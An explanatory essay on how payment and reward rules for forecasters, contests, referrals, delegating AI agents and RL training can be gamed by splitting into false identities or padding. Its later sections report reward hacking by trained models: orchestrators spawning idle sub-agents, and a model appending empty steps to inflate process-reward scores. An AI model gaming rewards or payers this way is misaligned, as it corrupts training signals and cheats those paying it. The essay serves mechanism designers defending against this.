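The owner's forecasts affect only the scores *s*ⱼ, and each score is highest on average when the forecast is honest. Spreading forecasts over identities therefore cannot raise the owner's expected winnings. According to *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016), rules of this form are the only deterministic ones that are budget balanced, anonymous, truthful and Sybil-proof, and that lower an agent's expected earnings when a rival's forecast improves.

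The protection holds only if owners deposit their stakes in advance and the payer does not cap the stake per account, because an owner could get around a cap with more accounts. Agents must also care about average winnings and keep their beliefs fixed whatever others report, an assumption that *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2015) makes explicit. An agent that learns from other forecasts may no longer do best by being honest.

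Devanur, Pennock, Wortman Vaughan and Yiling Chen pointed out that an agent that can see the other forecasts can make a guaranteed profit when they disagree, even if it has no knowledge of its own. If two agents stake $10 each on forecasts of 20% and 80%, a third that stakes $10 on 50% wins 60 cents whatever happens. The first two could avoid this loss by merging and forecasting 50% themselves, so the rule is merge-proof only for owners who make the same forecast. Keeping forecasts secret until betting closes makes the guaranteed profit harder to find.

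Since the winnings come from the losers, an agent that expects only an average score has no reason to take part. A payer who wants forecasts will usually have to add money. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a market where a client adds money, and proves that the payments remain Sybil-proof.

Changing the rule in other ways can bring back the gain from splitting. Under the original rule, an agent that expects to beat the average should stake as much as it can, so the size of its stake is a poor guide to the quality of its forecast. To make language models' stakes more informative, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, compare each agent's score with the average score of the others and charge the agent *c* times the square of its stake. The best stake is then proportional to the advantage the agent expects.

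But splitting one stake into two smaller ones lowers the total charge. Suppose *c* is 0.01 and an owner expects to beat the others' average score by 0.2. If it stakes $10 under one identity, its expected profit is $1. If it divides the $10 between two identities and the others stake $90 in total, its expected profit rises to $1.39. This figure accounts for each identity competing partly against the other.

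### Several chances at one prize

A payer who needs only one logo or one working program may offer a prize for the best entry. Suppose *n* owners have equally good entries, and independent luck decides which the judge prefers. Every entry then has the same chance, so an owner who submits *k* entries while the others submit one each wins with a probability equal to its share of an equally divided pool:

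*k*/(*n* + *k* − 1).

With ten owners and a prize of $1,000, this gives:

| Entries from one owner | Chance of winning | Expected value of the last entry added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $100 |
| 2 | 18% | $82 |
| 3 | 25% | $68 |
| 5 | 36% | $49 |
| 10 | 53% | $26 |

Extra entries are not always bad for the payer. Ten different logos give it more choice, and the best of them may be better than anything the owner would have sent alone. But ten copies of one program, each scored with some random error, give the payer nothing new. They only make it likelier that one copy gets a lucky score. (If the scoring has no random error, the copies simply tie.)

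### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many variants privately and were free to publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the site.

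The researchers could not see the private scores, so their study does not show how much Meta gained. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. It also objected that the size of the study's simulated gain from private testing came from an arbitrary assumption. That criticism seems fair, as the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about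 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

However, extra entries are valuable precisely when scores are noisy, so the margin of error does not answer the complaint. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the typical random error was about 11 points. The highest of 27 such scores would on average be too high by about twice that error, so entering 27 identical copies would gain roughly 20 points by luck alone. More votes would shrink this gain, which probably explains much of the difference from LMArena's lower figure.

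In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) later simulated copying using the site's published scores from January 1, 2026. One extra copy moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were largest in categories with fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and the very best and worst models gained little.

### Removing the reward for extra entries

An entry fee is the simplest remedy, but it has to be high. In the $1,000 contest, a second entry is worth $82 to an owner, so the fee must be at least $82 to deter it. An honest owner with one entry would then pay $82 for a chance worth $100. In general, the fee must be at least (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the value of a single entry, which is 98% for a hundred owners. Charging only for additional entries would spare honest owners, but the payer would have to know who owned each entry.

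A cap on entries per owner also requires knowing which entries belong to the same owner. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting each company to a set number of private variants at a time, such as three, and banning the withdrawal of scores. With ten owners, a cap of three still lets one owner raise its chance of winning from 10% to 25% by submitting three entries while the others submit one each. If every owner submits three, each has a 10% chance again and the payer has 30 entries to judge.

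Hays and colleagues propose a rule under which each company ranks its own models in advance, and the site caps each model's score at that of any model the company ranked above it. Suppose a company submits two identical copies, and the one it ranked first scores 1052 while the other scores 1069. Both receive 1052, so the second copy gives the company no extra chance at a high score. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, a company gains almost nothing from copying. They warn that a company could still submit copies one after another, ranking each new one first, until one scored high by luck. The rule also fails if a company submits the copies under different company names.

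Testing finalists on fresh data deals with luck more directly. The payer can let owners try as many variants as they like, then ask each owner for one final entry and score it only on new votes or unseen questions. Lucky trial scores then earn nothing, but an owner can still benefit from finding a better variant. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy did part of this. It allowed several private variants and marked the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. An owner with ten identities could still enter ten finalists, so the final test has to be large enough that a weaker entry rarely wins by luck.

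A payer who pays only for improvement over the best earlier entry doesn't need to know who owns each entry. Suppose the best program so far scores 70 and the payer offers $10 for each additional point. An owner who can reach 80 earns $100 by submitting that program right away, or $50 for first submitting one that scores 75 and another $50 for the one that scores 80. An exact copy earns nothing, whoever submits it. This is again a flat rate, here per point of improvement, and an owner who holds back part of an improvement risks a rival submitting it first and collecting the payment.

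Random error weakens this rule too. If the typical error is one point, an owner who resubmits a program that only equals the current best earns about $4 on average with one copy and $15 with ten. The payer could require an improvement of at least three points, which one copy would reach by luck about once in 700 attempts. But the payer would pay nothing for smaller real improvements, and two owners with improvements of two points each would have a reason to merge their work.

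## Paying agents that recruit or delegate

A payer may know only a few of the agents that could do a job. One of them may know of a cheaper or more skilled agent, but has no reason to mention a rival who would take the work. The payer can change this by rewarding introductions. If accounts are free, however, an agent can introduce another account of its own, and the agent's owner then collects both the reward and the pay for the job.

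### The red balloon contest

In 2009 DARPA, a US military research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and challenged teams to find them all. The winning team, from MIT, offered $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011, *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons*). The payments for one balloon add up to less than $4,000, however long the chain of recruiters.

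Suppose A recruits B, B recruits C, and C finds a balloon. C earns $2,000, B $1,000 and A $500. But C could first recruit a false identity and report the balloon under that name. The false identity then earns $2,000 as the finder and C earns $1,000 as its recruiter, for a total of $3,000. B's payment falls to $500 and A's to $250. The team pays only $250 more, so the other $750 of C's gain comes out of A's and B's payments.

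With *m* false identities in a row, C collects 4,000 − 2,000/2ᵐ dollars, which is $3,500 for two and $3,750 for three. Recruiters can do the same. If B places a false identity between itself and C, B's two accounts earn $1,000 and $500.

The MIT team described this weakness in its account, *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (2010). The team found no successful attacks in its data and suggested that the contest may have been too short for people to notice the opportunity. AI agents in a marketplace that runs for months would have more time to notice it.

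### Why payments that shrink with distance fail

Emek, Karidi and colleagues (2011), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Level Marketing*, studied sellers who reward buyers for bringing in other buyers, directly or through a chain. They considered three properties:

- Additivity: the reward for two separate branches of recruits is the sum of the rewards for each branch.
- Depth-level dependence: a buyer's reward depends only on how many recruits there are at each distance.
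- Child dependence: a buyer's reward depends only on the rewards of the people that buyer recruited directly.

Emek and colleagues proved that only geometric rules have all three properties when rewards stay within a budget but no single buyer's reward is capped. A geometric rule multiplies the payment by the same fraction at each further step, as the MIT team did by halving it.

Additivity and depth-level dependence imply a fixed payment *c*ₖ for each recruit at distance *k*. If *c*₁ is twice *c*₂, a buyer with two direct recruits earns the same as a buyer with one direct recruit who has two recruits of their own, because 2*c*₁ = *c*₁ + 2*c*₂. Suppose a different newcomer recruits each of these buyers. Since the buyers earn equal amounts, child dependence requires the newcomers to earn equal amounts too, so *c*₁ + 2*c*₂ = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + 2*c*₃, and *c*₂ is twice *c*₃. Repeating the argument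 shows that the payment at each level is twice the payment at the next.

Geometric rules reward false names even when each name has to buy the product. Suppose the product costs $10, and the seller pays $4 for a direct recruit, $2 for a recruit's recruit, $1 at the next step, and so on. A buyer with ten direct recruits earns $40. If the buyer first joins under a false identity and uses it to recruit the real one, the real identity still earns $40. The false one earns $4 for recruiting the real one and $2 for each of the ten recruits. After paying for the second copy, the buyer has $54 instead of $40.

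The person who recruited this buyer used to earn $24 and now earns $16, because the ten recruits are one step further away. Drucker and Fleischer (2012) point out in *Simple sybil-proof mechanisms for multi-level marketing* that this weakens the incentive to make referrals, which the rewards were meant to provide.

Emek and colleagues proved that no split-proof rule of this kind can guarantee recruiters even a fixed fraction of their least successful recruit's reward. If a rule guaranteed 10%, for example, any buyer who earned more than $100 could add a false identity as its own recruiter, pay $10 for the extra copy and collect more than $10.

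### Referral rules that resist false names

The simplest safe rule is to pay a flat amount for each direct recruit, set below the price of the product. If the product costs $10 and the payment is $4, someone who invents a recruit loses $6. But someone who recruits a music critic whose blog sells thousands of songs also earns only $4, because the rule doesn't reward indirect influence.

Emek and colleagues suggest keeping the geometric payments but ignoring each buyer's largest branch. If *v*₁ is the direct recruit with the most people in their branch and *v*₂, …, *v*ₖ are the others, the buyer earns

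Σ *a*^(depth of *u*) × *b*,

where the sum covers everyone in the branches of *v*₂ to *v*ₖ, *a* is the fraction kept at each step and *b* sets the scale. The payments of $4, $2 and $1 correspond to *a* = 1/2 and *b* = $8. The buyer with ten direct recruits now earns $36, because one branch doesn't count. A false identity placed above this buyer has only one branch, so it earns nothing and wastes $10.

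This protection holds only if the buyer's recruits all join through the same identity. With 30 recruits, an honest buyer earns $116. The buyer could instead recruit two false identities and have each bring in 15 people. The false identities would earn $56 each, and the main identity would earn $34 from one of its two branches and nothing from the other. The total is $146, or $126 after buying the two extra copies.

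To stop this as well, Emek and colleagues designed a rule that calculates the most each buyer could earn by splitting, then pays that amount to a buyer who has not split. They proved that the rule stays within budget if the basic payments are chosen carefully, but they concede that it is hard to explain to users and leaves many referrals unrewarded.

Drucker and Fleischer looked for simpler rules. *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) describes mechanisms of this type as trying to cap referral fees. A cap can remove the gain from false identities. Suppose the seller of the $10 product keeps the original geometric payments but pays no identity more than $10. A buyer with ten recruits earns $10 under one identity. Two identities earn at most $20, but the second costs $10, leaving at most $10. A buyer with two recruits earns $8 honestly, but only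 $6 after adding a false identity and paying for its copy. The disadvantage is that a buyer gains nothing from a fourth direct recruit.

Some such sacrifice is hard to avoid. *Fair and resilient Incentive Tree mechanisms* (Lv and Moscibroda, 2015) extended the theory to participants who contribute different amounts, including work instead of purchases. It defines a weaker protection, under which an owner cannot gain by dividing a given contribution among several identities, and a stronger one, under which the owner cannot gain even by contributing more while doing so, as the buyers of extra copies did. Lv and Moscibroda proved that no rule with certain other desirable properties can offer both the stronger protection and unlimited rewards, and they constructed rules that achieve either one.

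All these protections are weaker for AI agents because opening an account is usually free, so even a $4 payment for each recruit gives them a reason to register false ones. *Towards a Fair Allocation of Rewards in Multi-Level Marketing* (Rahwan, Naroditskiy and colleagues, 2014) describes Dropbox's referral programme, which gave 500 MB of storage to both the inviter and the new user. Without other checks, someone who invited a second account of their own would receive both rewards.

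Rahwan and colleagues propose using the Shapley value, which in this case divides each referral's 1,000 MB equally between the new user and everyone above them in the chain. In their example, user 1 invites user 3, who invites users 6 and 7, and user 3 receives 1,167 MB. If user 3 inserted a free false account between itself and users 6 and 7, its total would rise to 2,167 MB. Where accounts are free to create, payers should therefore reward recruiters for what their recruits achieve rather than for signing them up.

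### Passing on work that others could win

Rewarding results can also discourage an agent from recruiting others who would compete with it for the reward. Babaioff and colleagues studied this problem in Bitcoin. A bitcoin payment carries a fee for the miner who authorises it, so a miner who hears of the payment would rather not tell others. If every miner kept the news private, a single machine would have to authorise the payment, which in early 2012 would have taken about 60 days instead of ten minutes.

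In their model, a few seed miners hear of the payment first, and each miner can pass it to the same number of neighbours. Everyone who hears of it is equally likely to win. A miner can use false identities to lengthen the chain from seed to winner, though they don't improve its odds, since winning takes computing power. A scheme that pays every link for passing on the news therefore encourages miners to add false links.

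The solution sets a maximum chain length *H* and a payment *β* for each link, with the basic fee as the unit of money. If the winner is at position *h*, it receives

1 + *β*(*H* − *h* + 1),

and everyone before it receives *β*. Nobody receives anything if the chain is longer than *H*. With a fee of $1, *β* = 1 and *H* = 5, a winner in third place earns $4 and the two miners before it earn $1 each. If the winner adds a false identity before claiming the reward, the two identities earn $3 and $1, so it gains nothing.

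A miner in the middle could gain $1 by adding a false identity, if somebody below it wins. But the longer chain reaches the limit sooner, so fewer miners below it can be paid. Suppose there are 15 seeds and each miner has three neighbours to tell. If every miner passes on the news honestly, it reaches 1,815 miners, and each seed expects to earn 6.9 cents. A seed that puts one false identity before each neighbour cuts the number of miners below it from 120 to 39 and expects to earn 4.8 cents, while a seed that tells nobody expects 0.4 cents.

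These figures depend on competition from the other seeds. If the other 14 told nobody, a seed would expect $1.56 with the false identity and 93 cents without it, so honest behaviour is not a dominant strategy. Babaioff and colleagues instead eliminate bad strategies in rounds. Telling nobody is never best, so everyone can expect some competition. That makes long chains of false identities unattractive, which increases competition further, until the only strategy left is to pass on the news honestly. They also proved that no scheme can make it dominant for all miners in the first three levels both to pass on the news and to avoid false identities.

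The scheme with *β* = 1 needs 15 seeds and costs *H* + 1 times the basic fee. Setting *β* to 1/*H* lowers the cost to twice the fee but requires 2*H* + 13 seeds. A hybrid scheme offers seven seeds high payments over short chains. This creates enough competition for low payments over long chains to work for the remaining seeds. The hybrid needs at least 15 seeds and costs at most three times the fee on average. It is sure to reach 53% of the network with 15 seeds and 90% with 70.

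This deters false identities at low cost, but the model suits mining better than most agents' work because it assumes that miners have equal computing power and form regular trees. In a market where skill decides who wins, a strong agent may have much more to lose by telling a rival about the task.

### Auctions that spread by invitation

Sellers who want more bidders face the same conflict, because any bidder an agent invites may outbid that agent. Auctions that reward invitations are called diffusion auctions. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows how false names undermine them.

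Suppose a seller knows only A, who values an item at $20, and D, who values it at $30. A knows B, who values it at $50, and C, who values it at $90. Under VCG, the seller sells the item to C for $50 and pays A $60, because A's invitations raised the highest value from $30 to $90. The seller therefore loses $10. If A inserts a false identity between itself and its contacts, the seller needs both identities to reach B and C, and must pay each $60.

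The information diffusion mechanism avoids the loss by treating A as a reseller. A buys the item for $30, the best bid without A's contacts, and sells it to C for $50, the best bid without C. A keeps $20. But if A invents a contact who bids $89, C has to pay $89 and A keeps $59. Similarly, an agent that subcontracts work could invent a low bidder to push down the price it pays a real supplier.

Some bidders cannot be false identities created by A. The seller's own contacts are assumed to be real. Anyone connected to two real bidders by separate routes must also be real, because A's false identities can be reached only through A. Excluding all other bidders is not enough, because agents could then withhold invitations to make real rivals look suspicious and get them excluded.

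Chen and colleagues' Sybil tax mechanism keeps every bidder but calculates A's resale price only from bids that A cannot have invented. In the example, neither B nor C has a second route to the seller, so A's resale price is $30. C still pays $50, A earns nothing, and the seller keeps the $20 difference. If the seller could confirm independently that B was real, A's resale price would be $50 and A would earn $20.

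Without such outside information, the Sybil tax mechanism never pays anyone for inviting others, so agents have little reason to do it. A second version, the Sybil cluster mechanism, gives individual inviters credit for bidders who have several routes to the seller. It deletes some links at random so that each of these bidders depends on one route. Inviters can then earn money, at some cost to the seller.

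Chen and colleagues proved that no Sybil-proof auction of this kind can guarantee any positive share of the best value if it must never cost the seller money or leave an honest bidder worse off. Average results were much better in simulated networks of 100 honest bidders. Both mechanisms achieved clearly more value than an auction among the seller's own contacts, and nearly as much as VCG, especially when bidders had many connections. Both mechanisms sell only one item, and Chen and colleagues leave auctions of several items as an open problem.

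### A fixed price for the top agent

When an agent hires a sub-agent, which may hire another, the payer can deal with the top agent alone. Suppose the payer offers agent A $120 for an accepted result. A could do the work itself for $100, but knows B could do it for $60. If A hires B for $80, A earns $40 instead of $20, and B earns $20. A therefore has a reason to bring in the better agent without any referral reward. A's owner gains nothing by adding three fake intermediaries between A and B, because the owner still receives $120 and pays B $80.

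Chen, Wang and colleagues confirm that such contracts are Sybil-proof in a model where a question passes from agent to agent until it reaches one with the answer. Each agent promises the next a fixed part of the reward it has been promised. Adding fake agents to the chain only moves money between the owner's accounts. Contracts that give each recruiter a fraction of its recruit's reward, as in the balloon contest, are not Sybil-proof.

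But a fixed price can be expensive when the right agent is many steps away, because every real agent on the route keeps a margin. Suppose one agent in *n* has the answer and each agent knows only one other. Earlier work that Chen, Wang and colleagues cite found that the reward needed for a reasonable chance of success grows at least as fast as *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For *n* = 10, *n*! is about 3.6 million. If agents pass the question to more than two others on average, the required reward grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

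The top agent, A, also bears the risk that B fails. If B fails one time in five and A has to pay it regardless, A earns $40 four times out of five and loses $80 the fifth time. Its average profit is $16, less than the $20 it would earn by doing the work itself. A could pay B only for accepted results, but B would then want a higher price.

A also chooses the sub-agents, and has a reason to choose the cheapest one whose work will pass the payer's checks. This matters most for things the checks don't cover, such as how a sub-agent handles confidential data. The payer can reserve the right to approve sub-agents, as long as the price it pays doesn't rise with the number of sub-agents.

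### Paying each layer

Payers may still prefer to pay each layer, for example to reward a good introduction separately from the work. The risk of invented layers is greatest when each layer adds a percentage. If B charges $80 and every agent above it adds 10%, A bills $88. If A's owner inserts five fake agents between A and B, the bill rises to about $142, and the owner keeps about $62 instead of $8.

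Chen, Wang and colleagues propose a direct referral rule, which pays mainly the agent with the answer and the agent that recruited it. Others on the route receive only a little. The referral reward falls as the chain gets longer, and the payer chooses the answer with the shortest route, so adding a false layer lowers both the reward and the chance of winning. On a single chain of *h* steps, the expected cost grows with *nh*² instead of *n*!. However, the rule deters false layers only while agents are unsure who will win, because an agent that knew it had the only answer could still profit by adding some.

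The MIT payments show what it would take to remove the gain even then. By the argument used earlier for payment by headcount, each recruiter's reward must fall by at least half whenever the chain grows by one. A finder must also earn no less than it would by adding a false recruiter and collecting both payments. If a finder with one recruiter is to earn $2,000 and the recruiter $1,000, one set of payments that works is:

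| Recruiters in the chain | Finder | Each recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | – | $3,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 2 | $1,500 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 3 | $1,250 | $250 | $2,000 |

Nobody on this scale gains by adding layers, but a recruited finder can earn $3,000 instead of $2,000 by claiming to have joined alone. Any payments that deter false recruiters this way will have the same defect, because a lone finder must earn at least as much as a finder and recruiter together. The payer needs a record of introductions that the finder cannot erase, such as an invitation code that everyone must use to join.

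If the payer knows who owns each account, it can count neighbouring accounts with the same owner as one layer, so an agent gains little by splitting itself across several accounts. Otherwise, a fixed price for the result is probably better, provided the payer can check the result and the top agent can afford to go unpaid when the work occasionally fails.

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for delegation between AI agents mostly address problems other than false layers of delegation. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* concerns which model an agent chooses and how many tokens it uses. Shapley-Coop and SHARP divide credit among a given list of agents. The TokenProv protocol comes closest to addressing false layers, because its signed records show every hand-over, but the same owner can sign both sides of a hand-over. No published test of these proposals seems to have let an agent insert a false layer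 and collect its pay.

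## Rewarding steps and sub-agents during training

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a bonus for extra steps or sub-agents can teach an agent to split its work even if it never realises that splitting is profitable. A paid agent, by contrast, has to discover this before it can exploit a payment rule.

### A bonus for creating sub-agents

Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a reward of this kind and the company's efforts to keep it from backfiring. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, which creates and directs the sub-agents, and kept the sub-agents unchanged, partly to avoid having to divide credit among them. The orchestrator's reward for each attempt was

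*r* = *λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*F* + *P*,

where *C* rewards the creation of sub-agents, *F* is the rate at which sub-agents finish their tasks, *P* measures the quality of the final result, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights.

The first term is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything with a single agent. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first may score better by working alone, and then it never gets the practice it needs to delegate well.

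However, a bonus for sub-agents rewards the orchestrator simply for creating more of them. If a correct answer earned 1 point and each sub-agent added 0.02, fifty idle sub-agents would earn as much as a correct answer. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and added the second term, the reward for finishing, to discourage it. An orchestrator that creates sub-agents without giving them workable tasks loses that reward.

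But the orchestrator can raise this rate by adding trivial tasks, since those also finish. If four of five hard tasks succeed, the rate is 80%. Adding fifteen trivial tasks that all succeed raises it to 95%. The term therefore deters abandoned tasks but not useless ones. SHARP's credit, by contrast, depends on whether the team's score changes when a worker is removed.

Moonshot reduced both weights to zero over the course of training, so only the final result counted by the end, but it did not publish the schedule. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* argues that the orchestrator will later exploit any bonus strong enough to teach delegation early on, and finds no established theory of when to withdraw it. Once the bonus is withdrawn, the orchestrator is no longer rewarded for creating idle sub-agents, but it may keep doing so. If they do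 not affect the result, a reward for the result alone gives it no reason to stop.

### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot also limited how long an attempt could take, using a measure it calls critical steps. The orchestrator works in stages, and the sub-agents it creates in one stage run at the same time. If the orchestrator takes *m*ₜ steps in stage *t* and sub-agent *i* takes *s*ᵢₜ, the total is

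critical steps = Σₜ (*m*ₜ + maxᵢ *s*ᵢₜ).

Only the slowest sub-agent in each stage counts. Suppose a job takes 12 steps, and delegating it takes the orchestrator one more:

| Who does the work | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator alone | 12 | 12 |
| Three sub-agents, 4 steps each | 1 + 4 = 5 | 13 |
| One sub-agent does all 12 steps, two others do one trivial step each | 1 + 12 = 13 | 15 |
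| Three sub-agents with 4 useful steps each, ten with 4 useless steps each | 1 + 4 = 5 | 53 |

Dividing the work evenly among sub-agents uses less of the limit than working alone, while creating sub-agents and leaving all the work to one of them uses slightly more. But the measure limits time, not total computation, so in the last row, ten useless sub-agents quadruple the number of steps without using any more of the limit.

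Moonshot combined the limit with training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish in time, such as searching many independent sources. It did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. This is probably safer than a bonus for teaching delegation, because the orchestrator then gains from using sub-agents only if they improve the result.

Other measures of parallel work can directly reward padding. *SwarmBench* reports the combined duration of model and tool calls divided by elapsed time. An agent that works alone for 12 minutes without pausing has a ratio of 1. If it also runs two sub-agents on useless 12-minute tasks at the same time, the ratio rises to 3, although the user waits just as long. *SwarmBench* uses this ratio for evaluation, but using it as a training reward would encourage useless work.

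*Parason* (2026) comes closer to doing so. One term in its reward is higher when the longest branch is short relative to the total length of the text, and a model could improve that ratio by adding useless branches. A cap on the term limits the gain, and wrong answers receive a negative reward. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) gives a fixed bonus when the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold. Calls beyond the threshold earn no extra bonus, but an orchestrator with too few useful calls can still gain by adding useless ones to reach it.

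### Speed, accuracy and padding

Kimi's swarm performed better than a single agent running the same model. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the scores were 79.0% and 72.7%. On Moonshot's own benchmark, designed around large tasks that suit a swarm, they were 58.3% and 41.6%. The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent.

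The speed result is convincing for tasks that divide easily. The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the swarm could use much more computation. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator was limited to 15 steps, but each sub-agent could take up to 100 more. Moonshot AI tells customers that a swarm task costs several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task. Some of the improvement comes from splitting the material so that each agent has less to keep in memory. A single agent that cleared its history whenever the history grew too long scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, only 3.5 points below the swarm.

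These figures compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't measure padding. The relevant comparison would be between orchestrators trained with and without the finishing term. Accuracy and parallelism rose together during training, as they would if delegation were useful, but they could also rise together if every useful sub-agent came with several idle ones. The survey of orchestration traces notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training or separate the effects of its parts.

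A developer could test for padding by replaying attempts without a given sub-agent, as Yang and colleagues propose for estimating Shapley values. Ordinary training logs cannot replace this test because they contain only the branch the orchestrator chose.

### Paying for each reasoning step

Developers also reward individual steps in a model's reasoning, usually with a process reward model, a second model that reads a partial solution and scores its latest step. If the scores are positive and training adds them up, longer solutions earn more. Five steps that score 0.9 each earn 4.5 points, but the same reasoning split into ten steps that score 0.9 each earns 9.

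In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen model with and without step scores. Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised this to 30.58%. When step scores were added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training data and dropped further with later passes.

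The model had learned to add a long series of empty steps after its reasoning, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, the empty steps shown scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, yet the solution's total reward was 146. A correct answer earned only 5 points, less than 39 empty steps at 0.13 each.

Averaging the step scores does not solve the problem. A solution whose two steps score 0.9 and 0.5 averages 0.7, but adding two more copies of the better step raises the average to 0.8. Gao and colleagues tested averaging and a per-step penalty on artificially padded solutions, and found that under either method a repetitive solution could still score higher than a correct one.

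They propose two other remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and an empty step that scores 0.13 gets -0.37. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except the final step, which gets only the reward for a correct answer. If the steps before the final one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. These three rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and adding a hundred empty steps after them would not change the total.

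Delta does not completely remove the incentive to add empty steps, because training credits each step with the rewards that come after it. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a model that answers as soon as it is ready gets credit only for the answer, but if it first adds an empty step that scores 0.2, that step gets credit for the answer plus 0.2. The extra credit cannot accumulate over many steps, but it is positive. Applying Clip first makes it zero or negative, which may be one reason the combination worked best.

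With both remedies, the small model solved 31.44% of the problems. The remedies prevented serious damage, but the step scores then added little. The combination beat training on correct answers alone for five of the six models tested, but always by less than one percentage point.

### Taking the lowest score

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead value a solution by its worst step. An extra step can lower this minimum but never raise it. In their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with summed scores collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training with the lowest step score raised the average to 49.3%.

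The model still learned to game the scores after about 270 updates, this time by writing too little. It gave irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or no reply at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its high scores for these replies could not take into account that no solution would follow. In another version, the calculation penalised solutions for having more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. This resembles merging. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites other studies in which models used either many unnecessary steps or very few.

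Cheng and colleagues found that checking the final answers to 10% of the training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. But nearly all of the increase came from one benchmark. On the other four, the model averaged between 45% and 46% whether training used step scores, checked answers or both.

Checking answers does not by itself stop padding. In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from solutions that a program flagged as repetitive helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

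Moonshot deals with length more directly, by setting a token budget for each problem based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers. During some periods of training, a correct answer over the budget gets no reward if the model already solves that problem often enough. These periods alternate with periods without a budget, because models trained under a strict limit tend to cut their reasoning short on hard problems. This method shortened output by 25–30% with little effect on accuracy, and the model repeated its checks less often.

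### Rewards that cancel along the way

Rewarding progress can still be useful, because a model that earns points only for finished solutions may rarely earn any. Adding extra rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged.

Klassen's (2016) lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives the example of a bicycle that passes through four points on its way to a goal. Each move between points earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the developer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 on each round trip and can earn more by going back and forth forever than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when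 they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

The solution is to subtract, for each backward move, the bonus that the forward move earned. The developer can assign the four points values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal a value of 9, then add the change in value to the reward for each move. A round trip then earns no net bonus, and every route from the first point to the goal earns a total bonus of 9.

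In general, the developer assigns each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. The discount factor *γ*, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. In an attempt that passes through *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the added rewards are worth

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

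Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This depends on the starting point alone, so it changes every strategy's total by the same amount and the best strategy stays the best. (In the bicycle example, subtracting 9 from every value makes the goal's potential zero without changing any of the differences.)

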